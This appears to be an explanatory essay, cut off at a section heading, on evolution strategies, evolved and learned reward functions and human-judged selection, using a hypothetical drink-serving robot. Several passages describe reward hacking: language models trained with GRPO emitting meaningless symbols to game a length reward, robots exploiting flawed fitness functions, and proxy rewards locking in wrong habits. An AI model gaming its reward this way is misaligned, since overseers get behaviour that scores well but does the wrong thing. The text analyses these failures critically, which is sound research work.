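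When mutated, the evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even when tested with the much smaller mutations they had evolved under. So the robustness comes from the evolution strategy's averaging over noise, and evolution in general doesn't guarantee it. Both evolutionary methods also took more computing than gradient training. The evolution strategy used a million simulated walks and the genetic algorithm more than 62 million, while TRPO, the gradient method, needed less simulation than either.

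*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) gives a short proof that, as the population grows, the evolution-strategy estimate of the slope converges to one made by measuring differences in score between the noisy copies and the original. Both estimates use the same noise, so if the noise is large, both describe the average slope over a wide area. The proof is therefore compatible with the preference for plateaus.

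Robustness to changes in the weights would be useful in a robot whose network runs on cheap, imprecise hardware. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether it also helps in unfamiliar surroundings. There is no strong reason to expect it to help with goals, because a water robot that seeks tables could be just as robust to these changes as one that seeks thirst.

The same preference also favours robust exploits. Suppose a robot is meant to hand cups to thirsty people, but its fitness function counts cups that leave the gripper. Recognising who is thirsty may take finely tuned weights, while pushing a cup into every hand within reach works with rough ones. The intended behaviour is then on a narrow fitness peak and the exploit on a plateau, so an evolution strategy with large noise would converge on the exploit even if the intended behaviour scored higher.

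### Evolution strategies for large models

Some robots now use large pretrained models with billions of weights to plan or act. Until 2025, researchers had used evolution strategies to train whole networks of at most a few million weights, and it seemed unlikely that the method would work on much larger ones. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that estimating the gradient for a weight matrix of m rows and n columns from N random directions gives an expected squared error of about mn/N times the squared length of the true gradient. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would need about 17 million directions just to make the error as small as the gradient.

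Yet in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 noisy copies per step. They suggest that a pretrained model may need to change in only a few independent ways to learn a new task. Consistent with this, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models needed fewer copies. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters came within 0.01 of their 64-copy reward using 16 copies, while a model with half a billion needed 32. These results don't show that 30 copies would be enough for a network that starts from random weights.

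#### Cost

Evolution strategies save memory because they don't store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. But each noisy copy of the model needs its own noise for every weight, and moving that much data is slow. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of nearly 17 million. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models when the population was large. It also let the team use more than a million copies per step.

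With populations that large, they trained a language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model they trained by backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so the result isn't a clean comparison of training methods, but it shows that evolution can train a kind of language model that is awkward to train with gradients.

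Kaya and Hashemi prove that the update produced by thin noise need not be the gradient of any score, and they construct a case in which it pushes the weights away from an optimum. In practice, the extra sampling error at a width of 4,096 is only 0.098%. They also developed a version that needs less computation because it tests each random direction once instead of twice. Given the same training time, it significantly beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters and never did significantly worse.

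#### Accuracy

The usual alternative is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared the two on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, and GRPO raised it by 21.

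Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Qiu and colleagues' evolution code but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of their eight tests, usually by a few points. Two models appear in both papers, and their accuracy on Countdown suggests why the conclusions differ:

| Model | Source | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
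|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about equally well in both papers, but GRPO did far better in the second paper than in the first. Much of the evolution strategy's advantage in the first paper probably came from comparing it with a weak version of GRPO.

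Ba and colleagues compared GRPO, a gradient method, with an evolution strategy using the same amount of compute, and found that GRPO did better when the model had one attempt at each problem and the evolution strategy did better when it had 32. They trained a small reasoning model on maths problems and tested it on four sets of new ones. With one attempt, the model solved 47.7% before this training, 52.9% after GRPO and 49.9% after the evolution strategy. With 32 attempts, it solved 77.4%, 78.0% and 78.9%. GRPO tends to concentrate on answers the model was already likely to give, so the model becomes more reliable but tries fewer approaches. Using the evolution strategy first and then GRPO, with the same total number of updates, gave 52.3% on one attempt and 79.2% on 32.

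Single-attempt performance usually matters more for a robot, because it can't undo a spill. These comparisons with GRPO also used text problems, which a computer can run by the thousand. Trials on a physical robot are slow and wear out its parts, so learning less from each trial is a bigger disadvantage there.

#### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged skills the model already had. As they trained the model on Countdown with this method, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had stopped improving. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

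Ba and colleagues disagree that moving the weights far causes forgetting. In their experiments, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 40 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held up, although some skills got worse. When they undid the many small weight changes, the model kept most of its gains on the training task. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples and measured forgetting with one model and one test. Ba and colleagues tested four models and more tasks, so their evidence is stronger.

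One explanation for the long distances is that the weights drift at random in directions that barely affect the score. This matters for an agent's goals because the score doesn't measure everything people care about. If the fitness function never measures how a water robot treats a sleeping person, changes that affect only that behavior can accumulate. Tests of old skills might not detect them.

#### Reward hacking

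Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. They trained a language model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, not on whether the answer was right. Models trained with GRPO, a gradient-based method, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with an evolution strategy earned similar rewards but never did this in four runs at each of two settings.

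GRPO also stopped producing nonsense when the experimenters added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. So the evolution strategy's advantage in this test was that it didn't need a penalty or a search for the right penalty size.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the evolution strategy favors plateaus, because an exploit that works only with exact weights has a low average score once noise disturbs them. The second is that GRPO picks each word at random, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward, whereas the evolution strategy varies the weights once and keeps them fixed for the whole answer. In a robot, this would be like trying one consistent way of moving for a whole trial instead of randomly varying the motor commands at every moment.

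Neither explanation applies to exploits that are easy to find and hard to disrupt. In Shkolnikov's dish simulation, the controller that pushed constantly backward used no sensors, so noise in its sensor weights would hardly have mattered. If the noise is small enough for the update to approach the ordinary gradient, the protection that averaging provides should also disappear. The evidence comes from one experiment with one model and one reward, which justifies testing evolution strategies further but not trusting them with a flawed reward.

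### What goes wrong when people design rewards by hand

If the search will exploit any flaw in the reward, one response is to have an expert write a better reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well experts do this. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

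The test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score was the number of time steps on which it wasn't hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such reward functions with a simple learning algorithm and ranked them by the true score. Then they changed how heavily the agent discounts later rewards and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function was nearly useless at the first discount setting and very good at the second. Changing the learning algorithm usually changed the ranking just as much.

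Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, then had an hour to produce the best agent they could. Of these, 53% submitted a reward function whose best possible policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid, usually those with food and water far apart.

One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. An agent adds up its reward over time, so its best plan under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. It keeps earning 0.3 by drinking, while walking to the food risks a series of −1 rewards. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate.

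Participants also commonly overfitted their reward functions to a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues could assess this in 22 participants, and 15 of them (68%) had tried and discarded a reward function that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. Overfitting can be reasonable in this setting, because participants were competing for a bonus that depended on their own choice of algorithm, but it becomes a mistake when somebody reuses the reward function with a different one. A simple reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have worked with every algorithm on offer, but 97% of participants added something to it.

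For the water robot, this suggests writing down the true aim first, as simply as possible, and adding hints only if the robot fails to learn without them. Letting a program search for the reward avoids human reasoning errors, but the program can also overfit to the learning algorithm used in the search.

### Three agents in the same survival game

*The Odyssey of the Fittest*, by Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), allows a rough comparison of how different methods behave under the same kind of pressure. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote scenes for a text adventure, each with four actions to choose from. It also determined which actions the player would survive and scored each action's ethics from 0 for cruelty or selfishness to 100 for love.

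Three agents played the game:

- One was a neural network evolved with NEAT, a method that mutates a network's structure as well as its weights.
- One was a neural network trained by stochastic variational inference, a gradient-based method that keeps track of how uncertain each weight is.
- One was GPT-4o itself, which estimated the chance of surviving each action.

The evolved and gradient-trained agents went through three rounds of 500 scenes and three rounds of training, with danger levels of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. All three agents, including GPT-4o, then played 300 more scenes covering a range of danger levels. Their choices became less ethical as danger rose, with correlations between danger and ethical score of −0.94 for the evolved agent, −0.74 for the gradient-trained one and −0.88 for GPT-4o. The last two correlations were statistically significant, but the evolved agent's was not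 because its sample was smaller.

Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that selecting for survival makes unethical behaviour more likely. Their design builds in much of that result, because any agent that was good at staying alive would have looked less ethical. They instructed GPT-4o to make ethical choices generally harder to reconcile with survival at high danger, and their scoring guide assigned low scores to self-preservation. The scenes followed these instructions. At danger level 2, the actions that led to survival had an average ethical score of 78, and the fatal ones 65. At level 8 the order reversed, with 63 for survival and 79 for death.

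The fitness function also measured how accurately a network predicted survival, rather than whether it survived. Among the evolved networks, fitness had almost no correlation with ethical score in any of the three rounds, as one would expect from a fitness function that leaves ethics out. The gradient-trained agent's training score also left ethics out, and switching methods did not correct the omission.

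### When to use each method

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth formula links the weights to the score | Gradient training | One pass gives a direction for every weight |
| The part has no useful gradient, such as a body plan or a network that uses only whole numbers | Evolution | It needs only a final score |
| The robot must succeed on its first attempt | Gradient training | GRPO gained more than the evolution strategy on single attempts in Ba and colleagues' tests |
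| The system can make many attempts and check each one | Evolution strategy, possibly followed by gradient training | It keeps a wider range of solutions |
| Trials are slow, costly or dangerous | Hand design where possible, otherwise gradient training | Evolution usually needs many trials |
| The finished weights must tolerate small errors | Evolution strategy with fairly large noise | It maximises the average score of noisy copies |
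| The best solution needs precise weights | Gradient training, or an evolution strategy with small noise | Large noise favours broader, lower-scoring solutions |
| The requirement is short and a person can check it, such as a speed limit | Hand design | People can read the rule and test it directly |
| The designer wants to set drives or a body before the agent learns | Evolution in the outer loop and gradient training in the inner loop | Each lifetime of learning provides one fitness score |
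| The score leaves out something people care about | None of them until someone corrects the score | All three can produce an agent that scores well and does the wrong thing |

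## Evolving a reward function

More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' test wrote a reward function whose best policy was wrong in some layouts of the grid. A program can search for the reward function instead. It lets an agent learn from each of many candidates and keeps those whose agents do best. The designer still has to define what counts as doing well, but no longer has to predict what an agent will learn from a particular reward.

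### The procedure step by step

For the water robot, the search could go like this:

1. Define fitness, for example as the number of thirsty people who got a drink during the robot's lifetime.
2. Choose the environments, such as a hundred simulated buildings with the kitchen and the people in different places.
3. Define a space of reward functions. Each one might consist of three numbers: the reward for holding a full cup, for handing it over and for hearing "thank you". These numbers are the genotype.
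4. Pick a reward function, put an untrained robot in one of the buildings and let it learn from that reward for a whole lifetime.
5. Compute the fitness of that lifetime. Repeat step 4 in other buildings, with a new untrained robot each time, and average the results.
6. Keep the reward functions with the highest averages, make mutated copies of them and go back to step 4.

Only the reward function passes from one generation to the next. Each robot has to learn to navigate its own building, so a reward function scores well only if it helps robots learn in most of the buildings.

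### The optimal reward problem

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues state this search as a formal problem. Let A be a learning agent, R the set of reward functions it could use, and P a probability distribution over environments. An agent that uses reward function r and lives out its life in environment e produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. The fitness function F gives each history a score. The best reward function is then

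r<sub>best</sub> = arg max<sub>r ∈ R</sub> E<sub>e ∼ P</sub> E<sub>h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩</sub> [ F(h) ]

The inner E averages over the possible chance outcomes in one environment, and the outer E averages over environments. "Arg max" means the r that gives the largest result.

The set R always includes the fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness goes up. The best reward function in R therefore can't do worse on average than the fitness-based one. Whether it does better depends on the agent and the environments.

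The formula includes the agent A, so the best reward function can change with the learning algorithm, as it did in Booth and colleagues' test, or with the agent's lifespan.

### Rewards for things that don't count as fitness

An earlier paper from the same group, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), used a food-and-water grid much like the one in Booth and colleagues' test. Only eating raised fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

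The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so a hungry, thirsty agent gained 0.04 by drinking. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and results were best when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

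The 2010 paper's first experiment replaced the water with boxes. The six-by-six grid was divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half open for one step, and the agent had to eat on that step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

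The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of how much future reward it expects from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, and averaged the fitness of each over 200 environments. With lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the search found these rewards:

| Agent | Boxes | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
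|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fed | One open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry | One half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry | One half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

A box is half open only just after the agent has opened it, so the 0.1 and 0.2 are rewards for opening boxes, even though only eating counted as fitness. With the best reward, agents ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. With the best fitness-based reward, they mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which took ten steps on average, longer than walking to the other box.

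The best fitness-based reward includes a small penalty for every hungry step, which encourages exploration. The agent's table starts with values close to zero, so the penalty makes the actions it has tried look slightly worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries the new ones. Rewards that are zero for hunger and positive for food lack this effect, and they did much worse.

In a second version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no reward function could raise fitness during that time. The best one still penalized opening a box less than other hungry states, at −0.01 instead of −0.05. The agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and had already learned the route to them when food appeared.

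The second experiment used a different kind of agent, which built a model of its environment and planned with it. The agent lived for 10,000 steps in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only when standing on it. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The reward had two parts. One paid the agent for having just eaten, and the other paid 1 − 1/c for an action it had last taken c steps ago in the same place. Repeating an action after one step therefore earned nothing, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. The search set how much weight each part got:

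| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. Its model predicted food wherever it had found food before, but the next worm could not be there, so the agent got stuck. The best reward function weighted eating only about a seventh as much as variety, and the agent using it ate almost seven times as many worms as one that moved at random.

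Psychologists usually separate intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for a result. Monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without outside reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of motivation differ in degree. Evolution can make both eating and play rewarding because both raise fitness, though play does so less directly.

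### Why the best reward isn't fitness

The best reward can differ from fitness because the agent is limited. If an agent lived long enough in an unchanging environment, could observe everything relevant and used a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy, a simple reward for fitness would be enough. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants, but one with less understanding can do better if it also values things like eating and sex.

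A small calculation shows how lifespan matters. Suppose on each attempt the water robot picks up one of ten objects and takes it to one of ten places. One object is a full cup, and one place has a thirsty person, so a random attempt delivers a drink 1 time in 100. The robot chooses at random until a choice earns a reward, then keeps repeating that choice.

If the robot is rewarded only for delivering drinks, it takes 100 attempts on average to deliver its first. If it is also rewarded for holding a full cup, it finds the cup after 10 attempts on average, keeps picking it up and then only has to find the right place to deliver it. It delivers its first drink on attempt 19 on average. But suppose that, because holding a full cup is now rewarding in itself, the robot fails to hand over 1 in 20 of the drinks it would otherwise deliver, even after it has learned the task.

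| Attempts in a lifetime | Drinks delivered with a reward for drinks only | Drinks delivered with an extra reward for full cups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 37 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 933 |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 9,483 |

The cup reward gives better results until lifetimes reach about 1,640 attempts. Beyond that, the slow start without it does less harm than the robot's withholding of drinks. A search that used lifetimes of 100 attempts would therefore select the cup reward, and a robot that then worked for years would keep withholding drinks.

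### A tuned reward builds in substitutes for the real aim

The search finds a reward function that rewards whatever was useful in most of its environments, and each agent has to learn the rest. In the boxes experiment, food always came from boxes, so the reward function rewarded opening them. The boxes' locations varied, so the agents had to learn where they were.

This is a problem for alignment because some of what stays constant in training is only accidentally connected to the real aim. Learning can correct an agent's wrong belief about where the boxes are, but it can't correct a fixed reward for opening them. The agent will keep finding it rewarding to open boxes even in a world where they are always empty.

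Suppose the tap water is bad in some buildings. People there refuse the cup and accept only a bottle, which is one of the other nine objects. With a reward for drinks only, the robot does as well there as anywhere, delivering about 37 drinks in 100 attempts. With the extra reward for full cups, it usually finds the cup first and keeps offering it for the rest of its life, even though people refuse it. In 1 lifetime out of 11, it delivers a bottle by chance before it picks up the cup, which brings its average to about 8 drinks.

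Adding a few bottle buildings to the search would not remove the cup reward. In this example, the cup reward has the higher average fitness until bottle buildings make up about 58% of the total, because this substitute makes learning much faster in all the other buildings. The search might do better if it could also reward full bottles, but that would only add a second substitute.

The worm experiment shows that the designer can't always avoid substitutes by rewarding only the real aim. It is safer to make lifetimes in the search as long as the agent's lifetime in use, and to check which events the winning reward function rewards. A person can check a table of seven numbers by reading it.

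### Ackley and Littman's evolved judge

The idea of evolving the signal an agent learns from is much older than the formal problem. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated agent an action network, which chose what to do, and an evaluation network, which gave the agent's situation a numerical score for how good it was.

According to Abrantes and colleagues, evolution set the starting weights of both the action network and the evaluation network. The evaluation network then stayed fixed for life and guided learning in the action network. An action that led to a highly rated situation became more likely, whether or not the rating was right. An agent born with a bad evaluation network would train itself to behave badly, and selection could remove it.

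Ackley and Littman's method differs slightly from evolving a reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the basic signal, and the agent learns to predict which situations will lead to it. A hungry agent might come to value the sight of a closed box because closed boxes have led to food. As Singh and colleagues point out, Ackley and Littman evolved such judgements directly. This saves the agent from having to learn which situations lead to reward, but it builds in more assumptions. If boxes stopped containing food, an agent with an innate reward for food would stop valuing boxes, while one with an innate liking for boxes would not.

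Evolution also sets the action network's starting weights, so behaviors that agents first had to learn from a good evaluation network can gradually become innate through the Baldwin effect.

### Searching for reward programs

Trying every reward function on a grid of values soon becomes impossible, because each new feature in the reward multiplies the number of candidates. In the boxes experiment, testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each took 108 billion steps, and Singh and colleagues repeated this for several settings of the learning algorithm. They searched this way to see what good rewards look like, not to find them efficiently.

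Genetic programming is an evolutionary method in which the genotype is a piece of code. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied it to the task with food and water. Each program took the agent's state as input and returned a reward. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best evolved one beat the best reward from the earlier search, because its rewards weren't limited to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input slowed the search for about ten generations and then gave a slightly better result.

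Niekum also added two or four inputs of random numbers, which slowed the search relatively little. So selection can discard features unrelated to fitness, but there is no such pressure against a feature that correlates with fitness in every training environment, such as the full cup.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) names three kinds of problem where the method is most useful: varied environments, environments that change during the agent's life, and short lifetimes. Evolved rewards improved only slightly on the ordinary task reward when the environment stayed the same, and more when it changed or lifetimes were short, as one would expect if they mainly make up for the agent's limits.

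Reward programs can be hard to read, and an unwanted condition is easier to miss in one than in a table of seven numbers. Language models can now write reward programs too, as they do for robots in Eureka.

### Evolved rewards that fade and evolved rewards that last

Some evolved rewards, called shaping rewards, help an agent learn without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is its discount factor. The agent gains reward by moving to a promising situation and loses reward by leaving it, so it can't benefit from going round in circles.

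In 2008, Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve shaping rewards along with other parameters of the learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues consider this study the closest to their own, but they object that shaping is too weak for agents with permanent limits. A shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent's table with better values, which experience eventually overwrites. When food came late in the boxes experiment, a shaping reward for opening boxes could wear off before the food appeared. In the worm experiment, the agent needed an incentive to explore throughout its life.

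This weakness is also an advantage for alignment. A shaping reward can't permanently replace a correct basic reward, at least for an agent that learns long enough to find the best policy. A shaping reward for full cups would help the water robot early in life without giving it a lasting reason to keep them. It seems sensible to search only among shaping rewards first, and to allow lasting ones only if agents still fail. The guarantee doesn't help if the basic reward is itself a stand-in for the real aim.

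Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre evolved the internal rewards of a learning robot in 2007. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes how this work divides a robot's life into two phases. In childhood, the robot acquires skills under its internal rewards and does nothing directly useful. In adulthood, it uses those skills on tasks it is given. Researchers can then measure the value of an internal reward by how well the adult performs, since its benefit appears only there. The REAL robotics competition used the same two phases. A simulated arm first played freely with objects, then had to put them into arrangements it had not been told about beforehand.

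Baldassarre also notes that the two kinds of motivation change differently over time. Hunger returns after a meal wears off, while curiosity about a particular fact ends permanently once the agent learns it. By that standard, the reward for opening boxes doesn't count as curiosity, because it is the same for the thousandth box as for the first. A reward that depends on what the agent still has to learn would be less likely to leave an adult robot with a useless habit.

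### Learning the reward by gradient

Evolution gets one fitness score from each lifetime. Gradient training can get more information from a lifetime if the program can calculate how a small change in the reward would change the agent's fitness. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculated this by working backwards through a record of the agent's experience.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, developed a version that works with larger networks. The reward function is itself a neural network, with a memory of everything that has happened in the agent's life. Training repeats the following steps:

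1. The agent acts for a while and updates its policy to get more of the learned reward.
2. The program calculates how each weight in the reward network affected that update.
3. It calculates how the updated policy affects the agent's score on the real task over its whole lifetime.
4. It multiplies the two effects together and changes the reward network's weights in the direction that raises the lifetime score.

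A lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, which is too many to work back through. The program therefore goes back only a few updates, and a second network estimates how much the agent will score in the rest of its life. Zheng and colleagues found this estimate crucial for rewards whose benefits come much later. Evolution doesn't need the estimate, because selection happens after the lifetime is over.

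In one test, each agent searched a set of rooms for an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes, then moved for the next agent. A good reward function has to reward the agent for visiting new places until it finds the goal, and then for going straight back there. The learned reward encouraged this exploration, although nobody had designed it to. A table of seven numbers could not, because it has no memory of where the agent has been.

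The learned rewards also worked for agents with different learning algorithms and in environments where actions had different effects, while policies copied from one agent to another usually did not. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to do, while a policy captures how to do it. If the water robot had legs instead of wheels, its old motor commands would be useless, but a reward for delivering drinks would still apply. A flaw in the reward would also carry over, so designers should retest a learned reward when they reuse it in a new robot.

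### Making reward equal to fitness

Abrantes and colleagues tried to do without the outer loop. They reasoned that if evolution slowly aligns the reward with fitness, a simulation could give the agent an aligned reward from the start, and the agent could use ordinary learning to maximize it.

Their agents live on a grid, where they gather food, fight and reproduce. On every time step, each agent's reward is the number of copies of its genes in the living population. Agent i gets

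r<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> k(g<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>j</sub>)

where the sum covers every living agent j, including i, and k is the fraction of genes that i and j share. An agent whose only living relative is a child with half its genes gets 1 for itself and 0.5 for the child. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies that will be alive afterwards, with later ones counting less. This is close to what biologists call inclusive fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry.

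In the simpler of two worlds, five families competed and each child was an exact copy of its parent. The agents' behaviour went through four stages. At first they learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they got better at finding food and began to reproduce, which filled the grid with relatives, and violence within families peaked. In the third stage they learned to recognise relatives and spare them. Finally, agents too old to reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food.

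The researchers compared their method with CMA-ES, a relative of the evolution strategy that also adjusts the shape of its random noise. Agents using their method lived longer and formed larger populations. When the two best families from each method were put in one world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. The comparison somewhat favours learning, because CMA-ES was not designed for a setting where the other agents keep changing.

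Abrantes and colleagues argue that an agent's fitness depends on the other agents in its environment, so what counts as a good reward changes as they do. Over the four stages, attacking neighbours went from useful, when they were strangers, to harmful, once most were relatives. A reward that evolution had tuned in the first stage would have been wrong by the third, and the researchers argue that such tuning may never settle. The same would apply to a robot living among people, who change how they behave once they get used to it.

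A reward for gene copies avoids this problem because its definition never changes. But it depends on facts about the whole population, including after the agent's death, so it can exist only in a simulation. An agent also may not be able to learn from a reward that is in line with fitness, as the agent that ate one worm showed. Abrantes and colleagues say their reward isn't guaranteed to be the best one, and they used a version with more frequent feedback for the four-stage run.

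In this work, an "aligned" reward is one aligned with fitness. The agents had exactly the reward their designers intended and learned to kill strangers and eat their grandparents. Making reward match fitness doesn't bring fitness any closer to what people want.

### A 2026 agenda for intrinsic rewards

Another approach is to find a few general rewards that would work in any environment without being tuned by a search. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews the main candidates and how each can fail. An agent rewarded for surprise, measured by its prediction errors, can get stuck watching random noise, which it can never predict. Rewarding improvement in its predictions avoids this, because noise never becomes more predictable.

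A reward for gaining information has a different flaw, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". Each throw of a fair die gives about 2.6 bits of information, however often the agent has thrown it before, so the agent could earn reward forever by throwing dice. Another candidate, empowerment, measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Rewarding empowerment can keep the agent in a small area where it has plenty of options and no reason to leave.

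Belikov proposes combining such rewards and making the useless habits disadvantageous. In one of the agenda's three experiments, modules of a single network learn from separate rewards. In another, an agent practises movement before it chooses goals. The third, set in a world of predators and prey, is the most relevant to where an agent's drives come from. Every action there uses energy, and an agent low on energy moves weakly and erratically. Eating restores energy but earns no reward.

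An agent that kept playing with a toy would run down its energy and lose control of its movements. If its reward depends on that control, it should learn to look for food, even though neither evolution nor a designer gave it a reward for eating. The experiment would measure how much time agents spend on toys and how low their energy gets before they start hunting prey.

These are proposals and have no results so far. Belikov plans to compare prey that flees with food that stays still, and to run a version in which low energy has no effect on movement. An agent might chase prey only because it finds moving things interesting, and its behavior would look just like hunger from the outside.

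## Using human judgement as the selection test

Every search in the previous section needed a formula for fitness, such as the number of worms an agent ate. Nobody has a formula for how gently a robot hands a cup to a frail person, but most people could judge it from a short video. A search can use that judgement by letting people decide which variants survive.

In interactive evolution, people watch the variants and pick the ones they like, much as a plant breeder does. This takes no preparation, but somebody has to watch every variant. People can also compare two behaviours at a time. Comparisons tend to be more consistent than marks out of ten, because raters don't have to keep to the same standard as the agents improve. However, each comparison provides very little information. Another option is for people to write norms and have a judge score each agent against them. A language model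 can do the scoring cheaply, but it may reward an agent for describing good behaviour instead of behaving well.

### A crowd picking robots by eye

Matthews and Bongard's *Crowd grounding* describes an interactive search that ran on the streaming site Twitch from May 2019 to March 2020. The program kept ten simulated robots at a time, each with its own body and neural network. Every 30 seconds it showed two of them with a command, such as "walking", and viewers typed the colour of the one that obeyed better. The program replaced a robot when a rival had more votes in favour and fewer against. Half the time the replacement was a mutated copy of the rival, and otherwise it was a new random robot. Viewers could also propose commands, including ones that are hard to turn into a formula, like "being interesting".

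Over nine months, 1,058 people typed in the chat. The stream showed more than two million evaluations, but viewers judged only 28,409 of them. The robots barely evolved, with a correlation of 0.126 between viewers' ratings of a robot and the number of generations its lineage had lasted. Matthews and Bongard suspect that the 641 commands viewers proposed were too many for the robots to learn. A shortage of votes probably contributed, because about half of the robots got only one or two before the program replaced them.

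The experiment also tested whether robots respond similarly to words that people consider similar. Each robot received its command as a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. For each pair of commands, the researchers measured how often viewers ranked the same two robots the same way under both. Across all pairs, this agreement had no relation to how close the words were in meaning (a correlation of 0.002). When the researchers kept only commands with many votes, the correlation rose to 0.247 at the best cut-off. Only one of the six largest families of related robots showed the effect when analysed separately.

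This is weak evidence that evolved robots can share our concepts. A robot that ignored every command and kept moving would beat a motionless one at "walking" and "running", and lose to it at "standing". Robots like these would produce the same correlation without distinguishing any of the words.

### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

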